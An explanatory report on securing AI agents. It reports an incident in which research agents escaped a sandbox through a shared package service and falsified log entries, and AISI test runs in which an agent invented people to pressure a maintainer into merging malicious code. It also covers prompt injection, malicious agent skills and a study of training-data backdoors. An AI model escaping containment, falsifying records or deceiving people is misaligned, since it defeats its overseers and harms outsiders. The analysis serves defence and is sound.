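OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. The agents also lacked the products' system prompts, which encourage agents to stay within bounds. They lacked auto-review too, in which another model checks actions that need extra permissions. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol.

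OpenAI later tested what some of these safeguards would have done. In preliminary experiments, the system prompt and surrounding software from its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI designed these tests itself, after it knew what to look for.

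The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would break out of a sandbox. It is more useful as a test of the sandbox, because OpenAI had removed most of the other protections.

The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The findings are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each side checked, but both are reasons to store logs where agents can't write to them, as the six agencies recommended in May.

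### Three principles and a package service

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the failure to violations of three familiar principles. OpenAI blocked the agents' direct connections but not the requests that the package service could make for them, so mediation was incomplete. Agents in separate sandboxes could leave text on the service, which created an unintended flow of information between them. The access OpenAI granted for fetching packages turned out to allow requests to any site on the internet, far more than the job needed.

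Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, which the paper doesn't mention, is an even closer match because thousands of supposedly isolated agents shared the package service.

Narrower permissions alone wouldn't have prevented the message board because, according to Wijk and colleagues, agents could post to it with only the permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI would have had to give each sandbox its own copy of Artifactory or replace it with something much simpler. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that research environment.

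The analysis by principle is convincing about what went wrong, but like the paper's analysis of eleven earlier cases, it was done in hindsight. The designers had already considered outside connections, which is why they used an internal package service. They missed flaws in that service, some of which its maker did not know about.

### AISI's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of failure the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks that the agents had to break into. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

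In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. The counts for the two models involved were:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one long line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

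AISI stresses that no agent escaped or tried to escape its sandbox. The sandbox protected AISI's systems, as intended, but an agent with open internet access can harm outsiders without escaping. This was more a failure of policy than of containment, because the agents mostly used access AISI had granted.

Some of the conditions were unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or act against real targets, and AISI is unsure how far they understood that the targets were real. However, some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior.

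### The NCSC's interim advice

On 20 August 2026 the NCSC responded to several such incidents with interim advice for organisations that build or run agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* summarises the main items. Most have clear precedents:

| Advice | Older practice | What differs for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deny network connections by default and list the exceptions | Fail-safe defaults | Very little |
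| Give every agent its own identity | Separate accounts for separate programs | There may be thousands of agents |
| Use short-lived credentials that cover only the task | Least privilege | The task may change as the agent works |
| Sandbox higher-risk agents, and separate them from supporting services and the model's servers | Isolation | The agent may look for flaws in the sandbox |
| Log activity and name someone responsible for it | Audit and accountability | Someone must be able to step in while the agent is working |
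| Be able to halt an agent at once | Incident response | Staff can also cut the agent off from its model |
| Don't rely only on safeguards in the model or agent framework | Defence in depth | The safeguard may be trained behaviour |
| Decide how much autonomy the agent needs | No close equivalent | Ordinary programs don't choose their own steps |

The last item is the clearest addition. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), a summary by a technology adviser, describes a choice between agents that only make suggestions, agents that need a person's approval for each step, and agents that act alone. The more freely an agent acts, the stronger the other controls must be.

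The NCSC also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. It therefore wants organisations to examine the services an agent can reach, as well as its prompts and tools, before deploying it. Such a review might have drawn attention to OpenAI's package service. The power to halt an agent would have helped less, because in June OpenAI's staff considered stopping the run and decided not to. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

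The NCSC said formal guidance would eventually replace the interim advice, but there was no sign of it by late November 2026. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, published that month, still cites the August version. The NCSC issued new advice on 24 November, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, it covers the separate problem of criminals using agents to attack organisations from outside.

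### Poor engineering or a losing race

On one reading, the incidents happened because organisations applied known principles badly. OpenAI gave many agents the same login, let them share a complex service, and kept an evaluation going after an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as vital as ever, but that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

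The main evidence against this reading comes from what happened after the repair. OpenAI's staff found the first compromise, rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew about, but agents were back on the internet about two days after the rebuilt service came online. The usual remedy failed, at a company with more security expertise than most, because the software had another flaw that nobody had reported. If containment works only when every shared service is free of such flaws, few organisations will be able to contain their agents.

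The other reading is that containment will weaken as models improve. An agent needs only one route that its defenders failed to close, and better models will find routes faster and combine them in less obvious ways. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the behaviour was as much a failure of alignment (the models' aims departed from what their developers intended) as of security.

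*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident doesn't show that containment is inherently ineffective, because OpenAI had not applied the principles across the whole boundary. Engineers can also check a policy and its enforcement against a specification, which they can't do with a trained model. The paper admits that this checking is hard when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

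Their reply is stronger for small systems than for large ones. Even a very capable agent can't use a flaw that doesn't exist, and engineers have a realistic chance of removing every serious flaw from a small program with one narrow job. They have much less chance with a package service that accepts many kinds of file and contacts outside servers. But removing a service also limits what the agent can do. OpenAI still gives some research workloads a controlled service for fetching web content because the work requires it.

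Better models also help defenders, and OpenAI is using its models to search its research systems for weaknesses. It isn't clear whether defenders or agents gain more. Defenders can inspect the source code and settings, but they have to fix any weakness they find before an agent exploits it.

So far the evidence favours the first reading of July's events, since so many of the failures were familiar. It gives much weaker support to the claim that good engineering will be enough for later models, because none of the sandboxes in these incidents followed the principles throughout.

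### A fair test of containment

Such a test would put the strongest available models, with their safeguards off, inside a sandbox built to the best current standard. Outside testers would run it, with decoy organisations in place of the real internet. They would give the agents impossible tasks and plenty of time, because those conditions encouraged the behaviour at OpenAI. In some runs, they would tell the agents directly to escape. They would also check that the agents could still do useful work.

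Repeating the test on the same design as new models appear would be the most informative next step. The first reading would be right if the escapes came from wrong settings or forgotten connections and stopped once engineers corrected them. If each new model found unknown flaws in even the small trusted parts, organisations would have reason to doubt that containment could keep up and would have to depend more on models that don't try to escape.

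Nobody appears to have published a test in which a capable model spends days trying to get past a sandbox. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs. Biometric Update describes an independent assessment of a commercial gateway that blocks unauthorised actions by agents. The assessors examined 72 security claims and found none unmet. That is useful evidence about the product's design, but the article mentions no such test.

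## Whether testing, patching and continuous review still work

The assessors judged that gateway as it stood when they examined it. Ordinary software security depends at least as much on what happens afterwards, as people keep finding flaws and suppliers keep fixing them. This cycle still works for the conventional code in an AI application, but less well for faults in how the model behaves.

### The ordinary cycle

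Suppose a researcher finds that a widely used product builds its login query by joining pieces of text. What follows usually has five steps:

1. The researcher tells the supplier in private, which gives the supplier time to prepare a repair.
2. The supplier, or another organisation with the authority to do so, gives the flaw a CVE number and publishes a record of the affected versions.
3. Someone rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The rating depends on such things as whether an attacker needs an account and how much damage an attack can do.
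4. The supplier releases a patch, in this case a parameterised query, and customers install it.
5. The supplier's engineers add a regression test, which tries the old attack on every later version in case the flaw comes back.

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why patching suits conventional software. Most flaws come from programming mistakes, which a programmer can often correct with a small change in one place. Every customer gets the same patch, so a security team can tell from a version number which computers still need it.

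Customers often patch late. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, which summarises the NCSC's 2026 annual review, even state-linked attackers often got in through flaws that already had patches.

### What CSET expected in 2022

Lohn and Hoffman published their brief in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and many of their examples concern image recognition. They identified four ways in which flaws in machine learning differ from ordinary software flaws.

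Patches would be expensive and would fix only part of the problem. The winner of one competition to protect image classifiers from subtle changes to a picture gave its classifier additional training on more than a billion images. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided it did not justify retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

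Many systems would therefore stay vulnerable even though their suppliers know about the flaws, like old versions of Windows that no longer get updates. A repair could also make a different attack easier. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in a picture may help them make one appear where there is none.

Some flaws would affect only one user, because systems such as speech recognition adapt to the person using them. A supplier could not write one patch for everybody, and a version number would not show who was at risk.

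Finally, published attacks would be less useful to criminals than they seemed. A pattern painted on a missile launcher might fool a camera from most angles, but a single frame from another angle could reveal the launcher. Lohn and Hoffman concluded that researchers could publish working attacks with less risk than in ordinary software. They also expected responsibility for security to shift from suppliers towards users.

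The expectation that patches would be partial has held up well. Cost is less of an obstacle than it was, since OpenAI now continuously retrains the agent in its Atlas browser, which presumably costs far less than training a large model from scratch. The point about individual users applies differently to LLMs. Many customers share one hosted model, so a single repair can reach all of them. But their memories, tools and system prompts differ, so an attack may work on only some of them.

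The claim about published attacks has held up least well. Prompt injection requires only text, not a painted launcher, and EchoLeak worked against a major commercial product. Some responsibility has also shifted to users, as the brief predicted. OpenAI advises people to use Atlas without logging in to websites when the task allows it, check each confirmation request, and avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to deal with all their email.

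### A flaw in code and a behaviour in a model

How well a fault can be repaired depends heavily on where it is. On 6 November 2026 the vulnerability database VulDB published a record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source LLM tool. MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists the record under *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. A function that finds documents for the tool's memory accepted untrusted text along with trusted text, and the combination reached the model's prompt. The developer changed the code and released version 2.53.0.

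The other repair concerns the planted email, described earlier, that led the Atlas agent to resign on its user's behalf. OpenAI found no faulty line of code to change, so it trained a new version of the model against its automated attacker, moved all Atlas users to that version, and strengthened the safeguards around the model.

| | DeepSeek-Reasonix | ChatGPT Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A function mixed untrusted text with trusted text | The model followed an instruction in an email |
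| Repair | Changed code | A retrained model and stronger safeguards |
| How users get the repair | They install version 2.53.0 | OpenAI changes the model for them |
| How to check the repair | Read the changed code and test it | Attack the agent many times |
| What may still work | Hostile text that arrives by another route | A different hostile text |

An application that reads outside text needs both code fixes and retraining. A correct code fix blocks one attack route, however the attack is worded, and is then finished. Retraining the model may help on every route, but it cannot guarantee that any of them is safe, so that work is never finished.

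### Which flaws get a number

Flaws in AI products can receive CVE numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the organisations that assign the numbers may not decide whether to assign one solely on the basis that a product uses AI. They should also assign a number whether or not a fix exists, so a flaw in a system that nobody can patch may still get one.

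Other rules fit model behaviour badly. Getting past a detection method known to be imperfect does not normally count as a vulnerability, so rewording an instruction to get past an injection filter probably does not qualify for a number. The rules also call for separate numbers when engineers can fix two flaws independently. That is easy to judge for flaws in two functions of a program, but much harder for two sentences that make the same model misbehave.

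NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes assigning CVE numbers to the software that loads and uses a model, because that is where someone can fix the problem. NVIDIA compares the model to the database in a SQL injection attack, where the database works as designed but the application passes it a hostile query. Customers would usually learn from a model's CVE number only that the model is open to attacks that affect all models. NVIDIA makes one possible exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because customers could then identify and avoid a particular file.

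The comparison with a database is less convincing for prompt injection. Developers have a safe alternative to joining text into a SQL command, but they have no safe alternative when they give an email to an LLM. Under the CVE rules, when several products are vulnerable because they use the same technology, and there is no secure way to use it, the products share one CVE number. Applied strictly to prompt injection, this rule could produce a single number for LLMs in general, which wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

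NVIDIA is therefore probably right that numbers for individual models would add little. But under its approach, customers have no standard public record where they can find out if a new version of a model is easier to manipulate than the last.

By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records cited MITRE's entry for prompt injection. This is not a reliable count of prompt injection flaws, because MITRE advises that indirect injection may belong under a different entry.

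### Severity scores and the backlog

The DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw and a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product, both scored 5.3 out of 10 under the current version of CVSS. The REMS chat assistant would reveal its system prompt if a user told it to ignore its rules. That flaw exposes some text, while the DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw may also let an attacker alter data or disrupt the tool. How much harm either flaw can do depends on which tools the model can call and whether a person approves its actions, but a CVSS base score does not account for those factors.

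OWASP is drafting a score for AI agents. Huang explains in *Decoding the Future of AI Security* that it keeps CVSS and adds measures such as how independently an agent acts. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026. OWASP wants the results to inform decisions about whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it, which are sensible choices when a flaw has no patch. The score would be more persuasive with evidence that different people scoring the same agent reach similar results.

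Fewer flaws of any kind will get a second severity score. NIST used to aim to analyse every CVE record for its National Vulnerability Database, but in April 2026 it began to select records by risk. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, NIST's Harold Booth explained that "our ability to keep up is just not there". The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST will also no longer routinely add its own severity score when the organisation that assigned the CVE number has supplied one. Customers will therefore see fewer disagreements like the one over EchoLeak, which Microsoft and the database scored almost two points apart.

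Part of the pressure comes from AI that finds flaws in other software. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, some participants described a tenfold increase in reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Checking the reports had become a bigger problem than finding flaws. Chris Nims of Capital One said engineers could spend longer debating whether a flaw was exploitable than it would take to fix it. He favoured frequent releases and automated repairs, and said about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed had needed no changes from a person.

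The NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" and to turn on automatic updates where they can, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Its annual review goes further, concluding, as techUK reports, that finding and manually patching every flaw cannot keep pace, so technology should prevent whole classes of flaw. Developers can follow this advice in an AI product's conventional code, but not yet in its model.

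### What a clean test proves

*Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by the security firm NVISO, describes a chatbot that was never supposed to reveal its system prompt. Its unnamed developers tested it with known attacks, and it passed. Two days after launch, a user got the prompt with a variation the tests did not include.

Statistics can show how little a clean result rules out. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The highest rate that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time comes from:

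```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p ≈ 0.01
```

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of such attempts succeed. If the product then faces a million attempts of the same kind, about 10,000 could still succeed. Dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives the approximate upper limit on the success rate, so showing that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds would take about three million clean attempts.

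Even the 1% limit holds only if the attempts are independent and the real attacks resemble them. Testing 300 versions of one trick reveals much less than testing 300 different tricks. The limit also does not apply to an adaptive attacker, who does not draw attacks at random from the test set.

The regression test has a similar weakness. In ordinary code, one run of the old attack usually shows whether the repair works. But suppose a planted email fooled an agent 20% of the time, and after retraining the agent resists it ten times in a row. Even if the training had changed nothing, the agent would have about an 11% chance of resisting all ten. The team would need 14 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, or 149 if the email originally worked only 2% of the time. Developers can make a model's answers more repeatable by turning off the randomness in its word choice, but testing the same email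 would still not show how the model would respond to a differently worded one.

NVISO suggests testing whether behaviour stays within limits instead of looking for one correct output. A tester cannot list every acceptable summary of a meeting, but can check that no summary contains a password. Exact tests still work for the code around the model. For example, a test can confirm that a payment tool refuses any account that is not on an approved list, whatever request the model sends.

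### When the model changes and the code does not

A team's test results can also become outdated when a supplier changes the model, even if the team's own software stays the same. When OpenAI moved all Atlas users to a retrained model, the agent's behaviour changed for everyone at once. OpenAI meant that update to improve security, but a supplier may also change a model to make it faster, cheaper or more capable.

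Changing an agent's model can have a large effect on its security. Most of Pirch and colleagues' attacks on OpenClaw stopped working when they switched the agent to GPT-5.5 without changing its software.

Small changes in an attack's success rate are hard to detect. If an update doubles the rate from 1% to 2%, a standard calculation shows that a team would need about 2,300 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of noticing. Few teams will do that by hand, so the tests have to run automatically.

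A company can reduce the problem by staying on one version of a model until it has tested the next, if the supplier allows this, but it then waits longer for improvements in resistance to injection. The advice to install security patches quickly is easy to follow with ordinary software because a patch usually changes very little else, whereas a model update may combine the security fix with changes in behaviour. The ETSI standard's rule that developers should test a major update as though it were a new model is therefore one of its more useful additions.

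### Red-teaming, bounties and logs

Since no fixed test is enough, companies keep attacking their own products, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI, for example, says its automated attacker, discussed earlier, can lead the Atlas agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and has found strategies that neither the company's human testers nor outside reports had described. OpenAI uses the results for retraining, but an attack may also show that a monitoring rule or a warning in the system prompt needs to change. The company also plans to imitate attacks it sees in real use and train against those.

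OpenAI's use of an attacker to test its own defender carries over the old habit of continuous testing fairly directly. The main weakness is that both come from the same company and may share blind spots. The attacker also learns from a simulator, so it may miss attacks that depend on details the simulator lacks.

Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, bring in people with different ideas. NVISO cites figures from the bounty platform HackerOne showing that valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540% in 2025 and valid reports of AI flaws in general by 210%. Outsiders are therefore finding real problems, but products are not necessarily getting worse. More companies may have begun to pay for such reports, and the percentages are hard to interpret without the initial number of reports.

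Bug bounties are harder to run for model behaviour than for software bugs. If a company pays for every sentence that fools its model, one researcher can submit the same trick in a hundred versions. It is better to pay for a method that works reliably, or for a harmful action that the attacker completes. Anthropic did something like this with its rewards for universal jailbreaks. Companies also need to accept the reports. If a company closes a report as a model safety issue, as OpenAI did with Rehberger's, the researcher may not send another.

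Logs matter more for an agent than for a login form because engineers may not be able to make the agent repeat what it did. To investigate an incident, they need a record of the model version, the text the model had read, where each part of that text came from, the tool calls, and whether a person approved them. They can then turn the incident into a new test. These logs will contain private data, so the company has to protect them. Somebody also has to act on what the logs show. OpenAI's staff, for example, let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert in June.

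### Certificates and continuing review

A one-off certificate is most useful for the parts of an AI application that stay the same. Assessors can examine a reference monitor or a sandbox, and if the developer later changes 50 lines, they can review just those lines. They can't do the same for a retrained model, because training against one attack may alter its response to others. A certificate for the model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the next version, and it becomes less informative as new attacks appear, even if the model never changes.

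Continuous review transfers better for this reason, but there is still little evidence that it makes attacks harder. OpenAI's post about Atlas has no before-and-after figures. The closest thing to a measured trend is the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test, but Anthropic reported those figures itself, and some of the improvement may have other causes.

Better evidence would follow several products over a few years, some with continuous testing and some with a yearly assessment. Outside attackers would get the same time and the same information for every release. The researchers would record:

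- how many attempts the attackers need before they first succeed
- how often old attacks, or reworded versions of them, work again after an update
- how long each company takes to release a repair
- how many ordinary tasks the product still completes
- how many real attacks the company detects before an outsider reports them

If continuous testing works, attackers should need more attempts with each release, and old attacks should rarely return. But if attackers can still break each new version with a new wording and about the same effort, companies are only replacing known attacks with unknown ones. They would do better to spend the money on limits outside the model.

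## Whether supply-chain checks can cover training data and model weights

Few companies write everything in their products, so they also have to check what they import. A team that wants to use someone else's library for handling dates lists the library and its version in the product's bill of materials. It verifies the publisher's digital signature, which shows that nobody has changed the file since the publisher signed it, and then looks up the version in the public records of known flaws. If the library is open source, the team can also read the code. Each check has something definite to examine, but the checks aren't perfect. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which malicious Python packages were still available from mirror sites after their discovery.

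An AI application also imports model files, agent add-ons, and the training behind the model. Supply-chain checks work well for the code in a model file and partly for add-ons, but they reveal very little about what a model has learned.

### Model files that can run code

A trained model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, its weights. Many developers share them in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions that a small interpreter follows to rebuild the saved object. Those instructions can call functions, so an attacker can include a call that runs a command on the victim's computer as soon as the victim loads the model.

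*PickleBall* (2025), a study of pickle's security, found that people download repositories containing pickle models from Hugging Face more than 2.1 billion times a month. Almost all the malicious models on the site use pickle. Scanners usually look for calls to functions on a fixed list, so they can miss dangerous functions that aren't on it. *DITTO* (2026) identifies a feature of pickle that existing scanners can't track properly, and proposes a scanner that imitates the interpreter and records what a file would do without carrying out the dangerous steps. This scanner still has to distinguish malicious calls from those a legitimate model needs.

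A safer format makes that judgement unnecessary. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a file with a short header in JSON, a plain text format for data, followed by the raw numbers. The file has no place for executable content, so loading it can't run an attacker's code. Like a parameterised query, the format prevents an attack without having to recognise it. Hugging Face created the format, and the project moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that pickle's risk was acceptable when machine learning was young but would not be once sharing models became central to the field.

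As with SQL injection, the problem has persisted even though a fix exists. *PickleBall* found that unsafe formats were still common, and Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reports a flaw in a Hugging Face library that let a hostile model file run code. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.0.26, so customers could check their version number and update. Ordinary supply-chain security works in this way for the code that loads a model.

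### Skills that contain almost no code

Agent skills are harder to check because they consist mainly of written instructions, though some also include scripts. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step is to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The skill needs no malicious code, because the agent already has the tools to upload a file.

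VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported on 2 February that hundreds of skills for OpenClaw were malicious. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, had analysed more than 3,016 skills by then. One user had published 314 of them, all malicious. One of that user's skills supposedly provided data from Yahoo Finance. No antivirus program flagged it, because the package contained almost no code, but its setup instructions included downloading and running a program. On a Mac, that program stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

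VirusTotal found the problem by having an LLM read the whole skill and summarise what it would do. The antivirus programs could recognise the password-stealing program once someone submitted it, but the skill only directed people to it.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. The Hacker News (2026) reported an audit by Koi Security that found 341 among 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, or about 12%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills from two other registries, or 0.16%. They searched for suspicious patterns, ran the 4,287 matches in isolated containers with fake passwords, and reviewed by hand the 762 that did something suspicious. This makes their confirmed cases more reliable, but they may have missed skills that matched no pattern or did nothing suspicious during the test. *Exploring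 the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 cases by hand on ClawHub, but there wasn't time to review everything its scanner had flagged.

The raw counts also include many copies. Liu and colleagues attributed more than half of their cases to one attacker. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, but only 193 remained after Yang and colleagues removed duplicates. *MalSkillBench* concludes that most of the skills are familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting. That supports using the old methods, provided the scanners can also read instructions.

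### What scanners miss

After the February reports, ClawHub began sending new skills to VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw, the marketplace automatically approves a skill if VirusTotal's LLM labels it benign, adds a warning if the label is suspicious, and blocks the skill if the label is malicious. ClawHub also re-scans every active skill daily. OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet", since a skill that uses ordinary language to direct an agent to do something harmful won't match a virus signature.

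Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills still available between February and May 2026. One included 22 MB of padding, which made a file too large for many scanners to process. Another posed as a financial adviser and fetched a list of products from its publisher's server before answering any question. It then told the agent to recommend them using links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations without changing the skill, so a daily re-scan of the package wouldn't detect the change. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

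Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. The table gives results for some of the combinations they tried:

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| skill-scanner, fixed rules only | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner, rules and Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
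| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% |

LLMs improved detection most when the attack was in a skill's instructions. In one collection, where the malicious behaviour was written in natural language, skill-scanner's fixed rules caught 7.5% of the malicious skills. Adding Qwen3.6 raised this to 96.8%.

The remaining errors were often errors of judgement. Scanners blocked harmless skills for using passwords or keys, even when the skill needed them. One such skill made phone calls and sent its access key only to the service that had issued it. In other cases an LLM detected the malicious behaviour but classified it as harmless or outside its task. Whether an action is suspicious depends on what the skill is for, but attackers write the descriptions of malicious skills and can misstate their purpose.

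Even the best overall result, from skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, would produce many false alarms on a marketplace where few skills are malicious. If 1% of skills were malicious, only about 13% of the skills it blocked would be:

```
malicious skills blocked = 0.01 × 0.930 = 0.0093
harmless skills blocked = 0.99 × 0.063 = 0.0624
share of blocked skills that are malicious = 0.0093 / 0.0717 = 13%
```

If 12% were malicious, as in Koi's audit, the share would be about 67%. These figures assume that the scanner does as well on real skills as on the test collections, whose attacks weren't adapted to it.

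Using several scanners doesn't remove the need for judgement. Koc and colleagues compared three on 67,453 ClawHub skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged 14. The researchers, who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, conclude that the scanners look for different risks and that a marketplace needs several. This is plausible, but low overlap could also mean that each scanner raises its own false alarms. The dataset can't show which explanation is right, because an LLM made the final judgements after seeing the scanners' results, and the release contains no human labels.

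### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change what the model learns. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, it can pass its usual tests.

A data-only file format doesn't protect against a backdoored model, because the backdoor is part of the numbers that the file is supposed to contain. A reviewer can find a hostile function call in a pickle file, but a backdoored model has no corresponding line to read, because its behaviour comes from many weights working together.

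Kim and colleagues place model poisoning among attacks that require access to an agent's internal components. They rank these attacks as the most severe but less practical. Poisoning through public web pages might be easier, since developers collect much of their training data from the web. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents as long as those in the study described next.

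### The 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), giving larger models more training data, as developers usually do. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

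The researchers chose a simple backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. When perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, the text was noticeably degraded.

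The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on every size of model and raised perplexity by more than 200, but the researchers saw no successful attack with 100. The 250 documents had a similar effect on the smallest and largest models, although they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest.

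Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. In one, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B so that the model answered harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Answering harmful requests is more worrying than producing gibberish, but an attacker would have to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, perhaps through a contractor, and nobody has properly studied how practical that is.

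The main experiments are strong evidence that a larger training set doesn't by itself dilute a simple backdoor, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They don't show that 250 web pages could make a commercial agent steal files, which is a more complex behaviour and might require more examples. The researchers also didn't test whether backdoors from early training survive the safety training that commercial models later receive. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues cite earlier studies in which backdoors survived later training, but the conditions were different, so they call the evidence inconclusive.

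### Looking for an unknown trigger

A tester who knows the trigger can check for a backdoor with a single prompt, but someone who imports a model doesn't know it. If the trigger is three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, there are 8 × 10^15 possible sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 250 years. Getting close to the trigger may not help, because the language-switching and fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally when they saw a similar phrase. A tester with access to the weights might search more efficiently than by guessing, but would still need a method that works for triggers and behaviours nobody has described.

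A poisoner has to choose the documents before training, so the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Defenders lack this advantage against prompt injection, where the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study could examine each defence before choosing their text.

The developer can also tolerate more false alarms than a company filtering its email can. Discarding 1% of clean web pages probably wouldn't harm a model much, whereas losing 1% of the company's email would be a serious nuisance. In the gibberish experiment, a filter that removed 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, too few for a successful attack. But an attacker who expects such a filter can plant more documents or make them look less strange. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues, which taught a model to respond to specific prompts that never appeared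 in its training data, so a filter that searches for the trigger would find nothing.

### What a signature or a list can prove

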